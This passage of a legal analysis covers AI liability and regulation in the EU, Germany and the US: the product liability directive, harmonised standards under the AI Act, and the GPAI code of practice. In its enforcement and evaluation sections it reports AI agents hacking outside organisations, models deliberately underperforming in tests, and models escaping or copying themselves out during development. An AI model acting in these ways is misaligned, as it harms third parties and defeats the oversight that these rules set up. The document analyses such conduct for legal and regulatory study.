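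A consumer would have a better chance if the same worm damaged their home computer. Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced because a third party also contributed to the damage. The consumer would still have to show that the model is defective because it helps write worms, and the developer would argue that it was not responsible for criminal misuse.

### Defects, updates and the maker's control

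Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, several of which suit AI models closely:

- how people can be expected to use the product, and the needs of the group it is meant for
- its ability to go on learning or acquire new features
- its effects in combination with other products
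- safety and cybersecurity requirements, and any recall

According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. However, a product is not defective merely because a better version appears later. If a developer's next model refuses dangerous requests more reliably, that improvement alone does not prove that the previous model was unsafe.

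Under the old rules, courts judged a product by the safety people could expect when the manufacturer put it into circulation. The new directive extends this assessment beyond that date for as long as the manufacturer keeps control of the product, which includes being able to supply software updates. Manufacturers can usually escape liability for a defect that arose after the sale, but not if it comes from their own update or their failure to supply one needed for safety.

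This matters a great deal for a frontier developer that runs its model on its own servers. Because it can change the model at any time, it has to keep up with research for as long as it offers the model. A developer that publishes the weights can argue that it lost control on the day of release, since it cannot make anyone install a correction. If courts accepted this argument, developers would have a shorter duty to keep up with research when they released models in a way that gave them less control. Courts might reject the argument because the developer could still publish an improved version, and the definition of control refers only to the ability to supply updates, not to install them.

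### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. Under Article 9, once the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The manufacturer may also have to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which would prevent a developer from handing over millions of unexplained log entries.

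Under Article 10, courts must presume a defect in three situations:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage

The last of these resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal for American law. Courts must also presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. The recitals give the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such complexity. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

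The DIHK, which represents Germany's chambers of commerce, complained in its statement on the German bill that the evidence rules went further than the directive required and would cause disproportionate bureaucracy. For a developer that already keeps orderly test records, the extra work seems modest compared with the difficulty an outsider would have in proving anything without those records.

Article 11 keeps the development-risk defence but extends the period it covers. The manufacturer has to prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either when the product went on the market or while the manufacturer still controlled it. The recitals adopt the Court of Justice's test, under which the standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge.

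### The German act and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Germany will meet the deadline. According to Januschewsky, the Bundestag passed the new Product Liability Act on 8 October 2026, and it was published on 27 October. It takes effect on 9 December, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) describes it as the first comprehensive revision since 1989. Austria is late, and on 4 December its government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. An injured Austrian cannot directly enforce an EU directive against a private company, so until parliament acts, the courts can only interpret the existing statute in line with the directive as far as the statute's wording allows.

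The government's bill in the Bundestag kept the development-risk defence. Germany could not have abolished it for products in general, because Article 18 of the directive allows new exceptions to the defence only for specific categories of products and only in the public interest. A member state could try to introduce an exception for frontier AI models, but would have to show that it was proportionate. The old German act capped a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from the same defect at €85 million. The directive no longer permits such a cap, which matters for products that millions of people use at once.

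In September 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. The proposal, which also covered companies, would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

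The cold-storage company would therefore have to rely on national tort law. A claim in Germany might succeed, because the chicken farmer in the 1968 case was also running a business, and the vaccine's manufacturer still had to prove that it was not at fault. It is unclear whether courts would extend this rule to a model that a criminal had misused.

### A behaviour known only from a preprint or internal tests

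Suppose a developer launches a model in Germany in February 2027 and runs it on its own servers. In very long conversations, the model's answers stop reflecting warnings it gave near the beginning. A woman tells it she takes a blood thinner, and it warns her against a common painkiller. Much later in the same conversation, it recommends that painkiller. In June she takes it for a week and suffers serious internal bleeding. Two researchers had described the behaviour in a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review) in April.

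| Point in dispute | Who must prove it | What may help or defeat the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | The woman | Medical records |
| Defect | The woman | The court presumes it if the developer withholds evidence, or if she shows an obvious malfunction; a likely defect is enough if full proof is excessively difficult |
| Causation | The woman | The court presumes it if the injury is typical of the defect |
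| That nobody could have discovered the defect | The developer | Fails if accessible research or existing test methods could have revealed it |

Her chat history, her medical records and the preprint should make the claim plausible enough for a court to order the developer to disclose its tests of long conversations. The developer will say that it told all users the model makes mistakes. But this fault was specific and dangerous, and the developer could easily have given a specific warning, such as advising users to start a new conversation before asking about medicines. In the airbag judgment, the BGH noted that courts may presume people heed a clear warning unless the facts suggest otherwise. She would therefore have a good argument even if no engineer yet knew how to repair the model.

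The developer might object that nobody had reviewed the preprint and that thousands appear every month. The number of papers is a weak defence, because the law presumes that a manufacturer knows the accessible research. The lack of review is a stronger objection, because Marburger would count only hypotheses that have survived testing. A speculative paper about what models might do should not be enough. But if the researchers published the conversations that trigger the fault, the developer could test the claim in an afternoon by repeating them. Since the developer still controlled the model in April, it could not rely on the state of knowledge in February.

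The defence could fail even if the preprint had appeared in July, after the injury. The developer has to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, not just that nobody had. If the researchers had found it by holding long conversations with the model, anyone could have done the same in February. The defence would be much stronger if they had needed a testing method that nobody had invented before July.

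If there had been no preprint, and only the developer's unpublished tests had revealed the fault, that knowledge would not be accessible on a literal reading. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English judge gave unpublished research inside a company's laboratory as an example of knowledge that might not count. This reading could protect a rival whose model has the same fault, but it should not protect the developer, because its own tests prove that existing methods could reveal the defect. The test records would also support an ordinary tort claim that the developer knew of the danger and failed to warn.

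Failing to test would not have helped the developer either if outsiders could have found the fault with ordinary access to the model. It might help with faults that only the developer can look for, such as those that appear only in tests on the model's weights. The developer would still have to prove that the defect was undiscoverable, but the woman's expert would have difficulty rebutting that claim without the developer's level of access.

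## How European harmonised standards change the burden of proof

A company that sells a high-risk AI system in the EU has to satisfy regulators as well as any court that later hears a damages claim. It can satisfy regulators more easily by following a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the European Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal. The authorities must then presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which must show that the system does not conform.

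The EU has regulated toys, machines and many other products this way since the 1980s. Legislators set essential requirements in general terms, and engineers work out the details in standards. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* observes that the AI Act borrows from these product safety rules and so departs from earlier digital laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation. The act's most detailed requirements apply to high-risk AI systems. Some of these are regulated products or safety components of such products, such as software that diagnoses disease. Others serve sensitive purposes listed in the act, such as choosing between job applicants.

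### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

The Commission starts the procedure with a request that names the legal requirements a standard should cover. The request usually goes to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies. For the AI Act, the Commission asked in May 2023 for standards in ten areas, including risk management, the quality of datasets, human oversight and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC accepted, as the Commission noted when it updated the request in 2025. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards, and experts join it through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings to check that the drafts fit the act, but do no drafting themselves. Slides published by the Council of the EU recommend that national authorities also sit in on the national committees, to learn early what the standards will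 contain.

The national bodies then run a public consultation, called the Enquiry, and normally vote again on the final text. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to let delayed AI standards skip the final vote if the Enquiry went well. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee would address comments from the Enquiry in the next version. A standard might therefore take effect with a serious gap that an expert had already found during the Enquiry.

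A standard published by CEN or CENELEC creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has checked that it matches the law and cited it in the Official Journal. In a decision on medical devices, for example, the Commission listed new standards after finding that they satisfied the requirements they aimed to cover. Companies may ignore a cited standard, but they must then show in some other way that their product conforms.

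### Overturning the presumption

The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers. A company that follows a standard on keeping logs gains nothing from it in a dispute about accuracy. Where the standard does apply, an authority can still show that the company did not actually follow it, or that the system fails the legal requirement even though the company did. The second is harder, because the authority needs evidence of how the system behaves and cannot just point to a missing document. The AI Act therefore gives authorities access to a company's documentation and datasets, and to its source code if tests and audits have not been enough.

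An authority that proves its case can order the company to correct the system or withdraw it. It can also act against a system that meets every requirement but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

If a standard is inadequate, a member state or the European Parliament can file a formal objection, and the Commission may then withdraw or restrict the standard's citation. In 2015, after a German objection, the Commission cited a standard for earth-moving machines but excluded the clause on the operator's field of view. A manufacturer that followed that clause still had to show separately that the operator could see well enough. Companies and injured people cannot file such an objection themselves.

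If standardisation fails, Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications, which create the same presumption. The Commission must first have requested a standard, and the standards bodies must have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate. It must also be the case that no suitable standard is expected to be cited within a reasonable period. Common specifications are closer to ordinary regulation than harmonised standards are, because a company that departs from the specifications has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

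### Article 40 and the late AI standards

Article 40 of the AI Act applies the presumption to high-risk systems, for which the requirements include accuracy, data quality and human oversight. It also applies the presumption to general-purpose AI models, the category that includes frontier models. For these models, the presumption would cover the developer's duties to document its model and, for the most capable models, to assess and reduce large-scale dangers, which the act calls systemic risks.

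Nobody has yet used the second part. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated by its research service in October 2026, reports that the Commission had still not requested a standard for general-purpose models. The Commission refers developers to its code of practice, which creates no presumption. Under Article 41, the Commission also cannot write common specifications for these models until it has requested a standard. A frontier developer therefore currently cannot obtain a presumption that its safety testing satisfies the act.

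That may be fortunate. Suppose a cited standard required one particular test of hacking ability, and within a year every new model got nearly full marks. A developer could run the test, file the result and keep the presumption until the Commission restricted the citation. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these developers, would have to prove that the testing was inadequate. A standard on how to choose and update tests would stay useful for longer, but a developer could more easily comply with it while testing badly.

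The standards for high-risk systems are well behind schedule. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. The first standard to appear, EN 18286, sets requirements for AI providers' quality management systems, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The Commission asked for a new standard on this subject because the existing international one, ISO/IEC 42001, has different goals and definitions from the act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October, almost three years and five months after the Commission's request.

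The other requested standards were still in development in October. A list on the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité includes drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. The list also includes a finished European standard on the competence of AI ethicists, which creates no presumption of conformity because the Commission has not cited it.

The only presumption of conformity available so far concerns how a company organises its work, and the wording of Article 40 may not cover it. For high-risk systems, Article 40 refers to the requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Section 3. A 2026 amendment mentions a presumption for both sections, which suggests that legislators thought Article 40 already covered both, but they left its original sentence unchanged.

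### How the 2026 regulation moved the deadlines

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules. It cites the missing standards and the slow creation of national authorities among its reasons. The requirements for the listed sensitive uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. EN 18286 therefore helps companies prove compliance with a duty that does not yet bind them.

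Some of the experts who write the standards work for companies that benefit when the rules start later, so the postponement gives them an incentive to delay their work. However, the new dates are fixed, and a further delay in the standards would not move them unless Parliament and the Council passed another act.

A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date may keep selling the same type and model after it, as long as the design does not change significantly. This spares manufacturers from recertifying old products. But it also gives a company a reason to launch in July 2028 and then avoid large improvements, including those to safety, because a significant change would make the whole act apply.

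The regulation also determines when manufacturers can do without an outside check. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer may do this only if it also follows harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the act's requirements for the system. If any of those requirements is still not covered in August 2028, the manufacturer will need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state authorises to check products.

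The AI Act's high-risk requirements will no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can rely on the standards written for the AI Act.

### Why privately written standards count as EU law

An Irish builder, James Elliott Construction, bought crushed stone from Irish Asphalt for a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the building. The builder paid for repairs and sued under the sales contract. The dispute partly concerned a European standard for such stone, which a private association had written. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the EU court had the power to interpret the standard.

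In *James Elliott* (C-613/14), decided in 2016, the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard formed part of EU law, even though private experts wrote it and no manufacturer had to follow it. The Court reached this conclusion because the Commission had requested the standard, supervised the work and given the result legal effect by citing it.

This reasoning later affected who may read the standards. Standards bodies earn part of their income by selling them, so a person might have to pay to learn what a toy had to withstand. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on the release of nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, including their copyright.

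In March 2024, the Court of Justice annulled the European Commission's refusal to release harmonised standards (*Public.Resource.Org*, C-588/21 P). It held that these standards are part of EU law, and that the public interest in being able to read the law and know one's rights and obligations outweighed the commercial interest. The Court did not decide whether copyright protects harmonised standards, so it is still unsettled whether people who obtain them may republish them.

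Someone injured by an AI system can therefore ask the Commission for EN 18286 and have an expert compare it with what the company did. Outsiders have a much weaker claim to see the drafts on risk management and cybersecurity. The court's reasoning depends on the legal effect a standard acquires when it is cited, which happens only after JTC 21 has finished writing it.

### Two legal routes for one product

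Suppose a company in Munich uses a frontier developer's model to build software that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs, and launches it in October 2028. By then the Commission has cited a standard on datasets, and the company has followed it. A patient who is too ill to stand has her X-ray taken lying down. The software misses her collapsed lung, the doctor relies on it, and she suffers a lasting injury. The training data contained very few X-rays of patients lying down.

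The software is a medical device that needs a notified body's approval, which makes it a high-risk system. The AI Act requires its training data to be sufficiently representative for its intended purpose. Because the company followed the standard, the market surveillance authority has to start by presuming that the data met this requirement. To prove otherwise, it could test the software on X-rays of patients lying down, compare the results with those for other patients and examine the training data. If it proved a breach, it could order the company to retrain or withdraw the software. It could also fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but none of this money would go to the patient.

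Her own claim follows different rules, and nothing in the AI Act bars her from suing a company that followed a standard. In *James Elliott*, the Court of Justice held that the presumption did not bind an Irish judge deciding under general sales law whether the stone was fit for its purpose. The German airbag judgment leads to a similar result in product liability. The company can still use its compliance with the standard as evidence that its data were adequate.

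If the patient proves that the company broke the act's data requirement, the court must presume under the new product liability rules that the product was defective. Showing that the company departed from the standard would not be enough, because the standard is voluntary.

| | Market surveillance | The patient's claim |
|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | Whether the software may stay on the market | Whether the company pays her |
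| The company followed the standard | The authority must prove that the data breach the act | Evidence for the company, which the court may reject |
| The company ignored the standard | The company must show in another way that the data comply | Evidence for the patient, but not a breach in itself |
| The data breach the act | Correction, withdrawal or a fine | The court presumes a defect; she may also have a claim under section 823(2) |

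The two routes can also require different levels of care. Under the AI Act, providers must take account of "the generally acknowledged state of the art" in meeting its requirements. The German text combines the adjectives of the lowest German level, *allgemein anerkannt*, with the noun of the middle one, *Stand der Technik*. Whether the phrase means the lowest level or the middle one, it is less demanding than the test for the development-risk defence, which presumes that a manufacturer knows the most advanced accessible research. If one hospital had published a study in 2027 showing that such programs fail on patients lying down, the regulator might accept that practitioners had not yet absorbed it, but a court hearing the patient's claim would not excuse the company for missing it.

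### Breach of a protective statute

Section 823(2) of the German Civil Code gives the patient another possible claim. Anyone who culpably breaks a statute intended to protect other people is liable for the resulting damage, much as under American negligence per se. The patient would have to show that the act's data requirement protects individuals like her, that the company broke it and that the breach caused her injury. If she proved the breach, German courts would usually presume fault, and the company would have to rebut that presumption. Legislators wrote the high-risk requirements to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so she has a good argument that they protect patients. No court can have tested this argument yet, because the requirements do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

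Germany's Federal Court of Justice has treated EU product rules as protective statutes before. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, even though the German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified its quality system. A health insurer sued TÜV Rheinland, and in 2020 the court held that the rules on notified bodies' duties protect patients. A notified body that approves AI software carelessly could face the same kind of claim. The PIP case also shows that a certified quality system is weak evidence about the product if the manufacturer deceives its inspectors.

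In 2023, following a ruling by the Court of Justice, German judges decided a case about diesel cars with illegal emissions software. They held that the EU's approval rules also protect buyers' financial interests, and allowed buyers to recover between 5% and 15% of the price. The manufacturers were liable even though the authorities had approved these types of car.

This matters because section 823(2) can cover losses that product liability law leaves out. Suppose the hospital has to re-examine 2,000 old X-rays at €30 each. It can't recover the €60,000 under the product liability directive, because only individuals can claim. Apart from any rights under its contract, the hospital could argue that the company broke a protective statute, but it would have to show that legislators meant to protect its finances as well as its patients' health. In the diesel case, the Court of Justice found that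 EU law protected car buyers' financial interests, relying on the certificate of conformity they receive from the manufacturer. The CE mark on a high-risk AI system also indicates conformity, but it seems a weaker basis for finding that the law protects buyers' finances.

The cold-storage company in the malware example would have a harder case against a frontier developer. It could argue that the developer broke its duty under the AI Act to reduce systemic risks. The developer would answer that this duty protects society in general, whereas German courts require a statute to protect individuals as well. The act's definition of systemic risk, which refers to effects on public safety and society as a whole, supports the developer. But a computer worm harms society by damaging one business after another. If the courts accepted this argument, the duty would become a basis for damages claims as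 well as fines.

### Who decides which risks are acceptable

It is partly a value judgment how many collapsed lungs a program may miss, and whether it may miss more of them in one group of patients than in another. Critics object that private standards bodies make these judgments, although nobody elected their members and much of the work happens out of public view. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about the transparency and inclusiveness of AI standard-setting. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho responded on 27 November 2026 by asking the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

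The draft standard on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*. The engineers on JTC 21 have thus left the value judgement to the company whose product is being assessed. In the *Kalkar* case, the equivalent judgement about reactors belonged to the government. If the Commission cited such a standard, a company could set lenient criteria, meet them and claim the presumption of conformity, and an authority that thought the criteria too lenient would have to prove it.

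Defenders of the system can point to several controls. Article 40 requires those involved in standard-setting to seek a balanced representation of interests. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The Commission reviews each standard before citing it, governments can object, and the presumption can always be rebutted.

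These controls rebut the criticism that the standards bodies work unsupervised, but they do less to correct an imbalance within the committee. ANEC can argue for stricter rules, but only the national standards bodies vote, and under the accelerated procedure critical comments may not be addressed until the next version. In its review, the Commission can more easily catch a standard that omits a requirement than one that covers it too leniently, because the act does not specify how much risk is too much.

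Legislators could have kept more of these judgements by setting acceptable error rates and asking engineers only how to measure them. But one rate could hardly suit both a program that reads X-rays and one that sorts job applications. The Commission could set separate limits for particular uses when it requests a standard. Engineers would still do the technical work, and an official would be answerable for those limits.

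## What the EU code of practice asks of frontier developers

Because no harmonised standard exists for their models, most leading Western developers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Article 55 of the act sets out the duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. As Kierans and colleagues explain, the act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate others. The developer of such a model must:

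- evaluate it with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", which includes attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity

The act does not define "state of the art" or specify how much cybersecurity is adequate. Article 56 therefore required the AI Office to encourage more detailed codes, with a deadline of 2 May 2025. Independent experts drafted the code over several rounds, with comments from developers and civil society. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was still open for comment in late March, and the final text appeared on 10 July, ten weeks late. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the work on the Safety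 and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to less advanced models too.

### How the code differs from a presumption of conformity

Under Article 55, a developer may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, but only following a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity. A developer that follows neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance.

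Neither route guarantees that the developer has complied. An authority can rebut the presumption, and the code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The routes differ in who loses when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the AI Office doubts a developer's tests of hacking ability, and the experts it consults are evenly divided. If the developer had followed a harmonised standard on such tests, the AI Office would have to accept them, because it could not prove a breach. If the developer had followed the code, the AI Office could still find this recognised form of proof unconvincing and demand more. The difference would be smaller if the Commission wanted to impose a fine, because the developer would then argue that the Commission must prove any infringement it punishes, as it must in competition cases.

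In practice, following the code still gives a developer considerable protection. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission would therefore find it awkward to argue that a developer had followed the whole code and still broken the act.

The Commission could once approve a code and give it "general validity" in the EU, but the European Parliament and Council removed that power in the 2026 regulation. The Commission can still write common rules for these models, but only if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. As long as the code counts as adequate, nobody can impose it on a developer that refuses to sign.

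### Best practice, state of the art and "appropriate"

The code's glossary defines the state of the art as going "beyond best practice", which makes it the higher of the two standards. Whether a measure is "appropriate", the third main term, depends on what the measure has to achieve.

| Term | Meaning in the code | Nearest German level | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best practice | What developers of these models accept as the best methods at the time | Accepted rules of technology | A few companies' opinions count, and a method need not have proved itself in practice |
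| State of the art | The forefront of research, governance and technology | Between the middle and highest levels | A method need not be ready for ordinary use, but the definition does not demand the impossible |
| Appropriate | Suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk | None | It can require best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative |

According to the code's introduction, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. This is close to the *Kalkar* decision, under which the necessary precautions could be old or new. But the code also requires proportionality, which a literal reading of *Kalkar* leaves out.

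The code requires model evaluation, risk modelling and risk estimation to be "at least state-of-the-art", but safeguards such as filters need only be appropriate. A developer may therefore use an old filter if good tests show that it works. This approach is sensible but relies heavily on those tests.

Under a stricter rule, which uses none of the three terms, a developer may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If the precaution that would make them acceptable doesn't exist yet, the developer has to stop, much as the German authority would have had to refuse a reactor licence. But under the code the developer sets the criteria and makes the decision itself.

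The code's glossary does not bind the EU's Court of Justice. A developer could argue that "state of the art" in Article 55 means only the middle of the three German levels of technical care, and that the code's definition demands more than the law does.

### Model evaluation from first test to final report

The developer from the malware example is now preparing to release a new model in the EU. If it has signed the code, it must examine the same four risks as every other signatory: large-scale cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

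While building a model, the developer runs quick tests at trigger points it has chosen, such as a certain amount of training. Before release, it must carry out a full assessment with evaluations that are accurate, reproducible and a good guide to behaviour outside the test. Testers must match the skill and tools of likely attackers and guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model solves 40% of hacking tasks with simple prompts but 70% with tools a criminal gang could build. The developer cannot rely on the lower score. It must also test its safeguards against people trying to get around them. If it wants to leave out the malware filter, it must justify the risk of doing so.

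The code treats 20 working days as a suitable period for most evaluations. The testers need relevant expertise, enough computing power, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators who are financially independent of the developer must test the model as well. The developer may do without them if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. If it found nobody, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

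The developer submits the evidence to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report includes all the test results needed to understand the risks, an explanation of how the developer obtained them, and a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the developer can't pick only favorable ones. The developer keeps its documentation for at least ten years after release, and must be able to explain why it chose a particular state-of-the-art method.

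The AI Office normally receives the report by the day of release. It may allow up to 15 more working days if the developer is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report. The code does not require the Office's approval before release. For its most capable models, the developer generally has to update the report every six months, and sooner if better test methods cast doubt on the report's conclusions. The public receives at most a summary of the report.

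The chapter can be more specific about protecting model weights, because computer security is an older field. It lists measures such as strong encryption, multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, and UNINET placed the last two at the middle German level. A developer may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. It must plan for insiders and for outside attackers equivalent to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A hostile government could spend far more, and under the code the developer decides whether to expect an attack from one.

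### Signatories and enforcement

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that had signed the whole code by September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list either. Companies that have not signed must still meet the duties in Article 55 of the AI Act if they offer general-purpose models with systemic risk in the EU.

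The Commission's page still had the July 2025 text, with no mention of a revision. The duties can become stricter even without a revision, because the glossary ties best practice to what developers accept "at any given point in time". The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that is meant to keep their application of the code consistent.

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The AI Office can now demand documents, examine models and order corrections (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It can also fine developers up to the same maximum as for breaches of the high-risk rules. In September a Commission spokesman said it could also recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern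 mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), on the blog TIC's en la Web, puts the number of recipients at more than thirty.

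In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during development. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, but Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from development. The two provisions might fit together if the duty began at release and then required the developer to show that it had dealt with development risks too. On that reading, the act would not cover a model that escaped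 and never went on the market. The code requires signatories to isolate models so that they cannot copy themselves out, and to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. But the AI Office enforces the act, not the code, so signing the code does not extend the office's powers.

### Objections from developers and safety researchers

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. The rule on outside evaluators partly supports his objection, since Article 55 of the act does not mention them. But a company may decline to sign the code and prove its compliance another way. Outside testing also seems a reasonable reading of the duty to evaluate models well, because a developer that wants to release a model has little reason to search hard for its most dangerous abilities.

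The law firm Latham & Watkins warns that the code's detailed compliance and audit structures may clash with companies' existing processes, and that the criteria for reporting serious incidents remain unsettled. The code sets reporting deadlines, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to health or property. But it doesn't define how severe a cybersecurity breach must be to count as serious, so the complaint about reporting criteria is fair for borderline cases.

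Kierans and colleagues argue that auditing must begin in the first stages of development, since companies may use their strongest models internally for long periods without regulators knowing. The code only partly addresses this. Signatories must run lighter tests throughout development, but they don't have to give the AI Office a Model Report until they put a model on the market, so a developer could use a model for its own research for years without filing one.

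Another weakness is that each developer sets its own limits for acceptable risk. The limits for the four main risks must be measurable, and the developer must add a safety margin, but a lenient limit can meet both conditions. A statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu defends the chapter as the best framework of its kind, though it acknowledges "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. The chapter's defenders can add that the AI Office sees each developer's reasoning and can challenge it.

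That answer depends on the AI Office having enough experts. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, describes the 38-person enforcement team that the EU presented in July 2026. That is about one person for each company that received the first requests. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

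### The code as evidence of due care

A court hearing a damages claim could probably treat the code like other voluntary standards, as evidence that does not settle the case. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Safety and Security chapter as a "minimum standard of practice" that may shape expectations worldwide. The chapter would be more useful evidence than a certificate for a company's management system, because it concerns the testing of particular models. Independent experts led the drafting of the code, so a defendant could not easily dismiss it as the work of competitors.

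If the cold-storage company sued a signatory in the United States, it could point out that the developer had tested the model for only five days or used no outside evaluators. The developer would answer that the code is for European regulators and gives 20 days of testing only as an example. A jury might still wonder why the developer had accepted these precautions as workable and then not taken them.

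The code would be less useful in a lawsuit against a developer that never signed it. Its competitors' signatures show what they promised, but industry custom depends on what companies do. The competitors' Model Reports could show what they did, but the AI Office has to keep the information in those reports confidential, and a court may hesitate to order companies outside the lawsuit to hand the reports over.

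Compliance with the code would be good evidence that a developer had tested carefully. It would be weaker evidence that releasing the model was reasonable, since a jury could find the limit the developer set for acceptable risk too lenient. The code also states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this would not stop a victim from relying on the facts in the report.

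If a German court accepted that Article 55 protects individual victims, it could use the code to work out what the article required. It would have less reason to apply the code's definition of the state of the art in an ordinary product case. Under the airbag judgment, a manufacturer must use safer designs that are ready for production at a reasonable cost, but the code's definition includes the forefront of research, which may include methods that no company has yet made reliable.

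## American statutes, safe harbours and outside auditors

American legislators have written nothing as detailed as the EU's code. Some have tried to put a general duty of care into a statute. Others either require developers to publish and follow their own safety rules or protect companies from lawsuits if they follow a recognised framework or hold a private certificate. An injured person's chances in court depend heavily on which approach a state chooses.

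### California's vetoed duty of care

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care that their models did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure.

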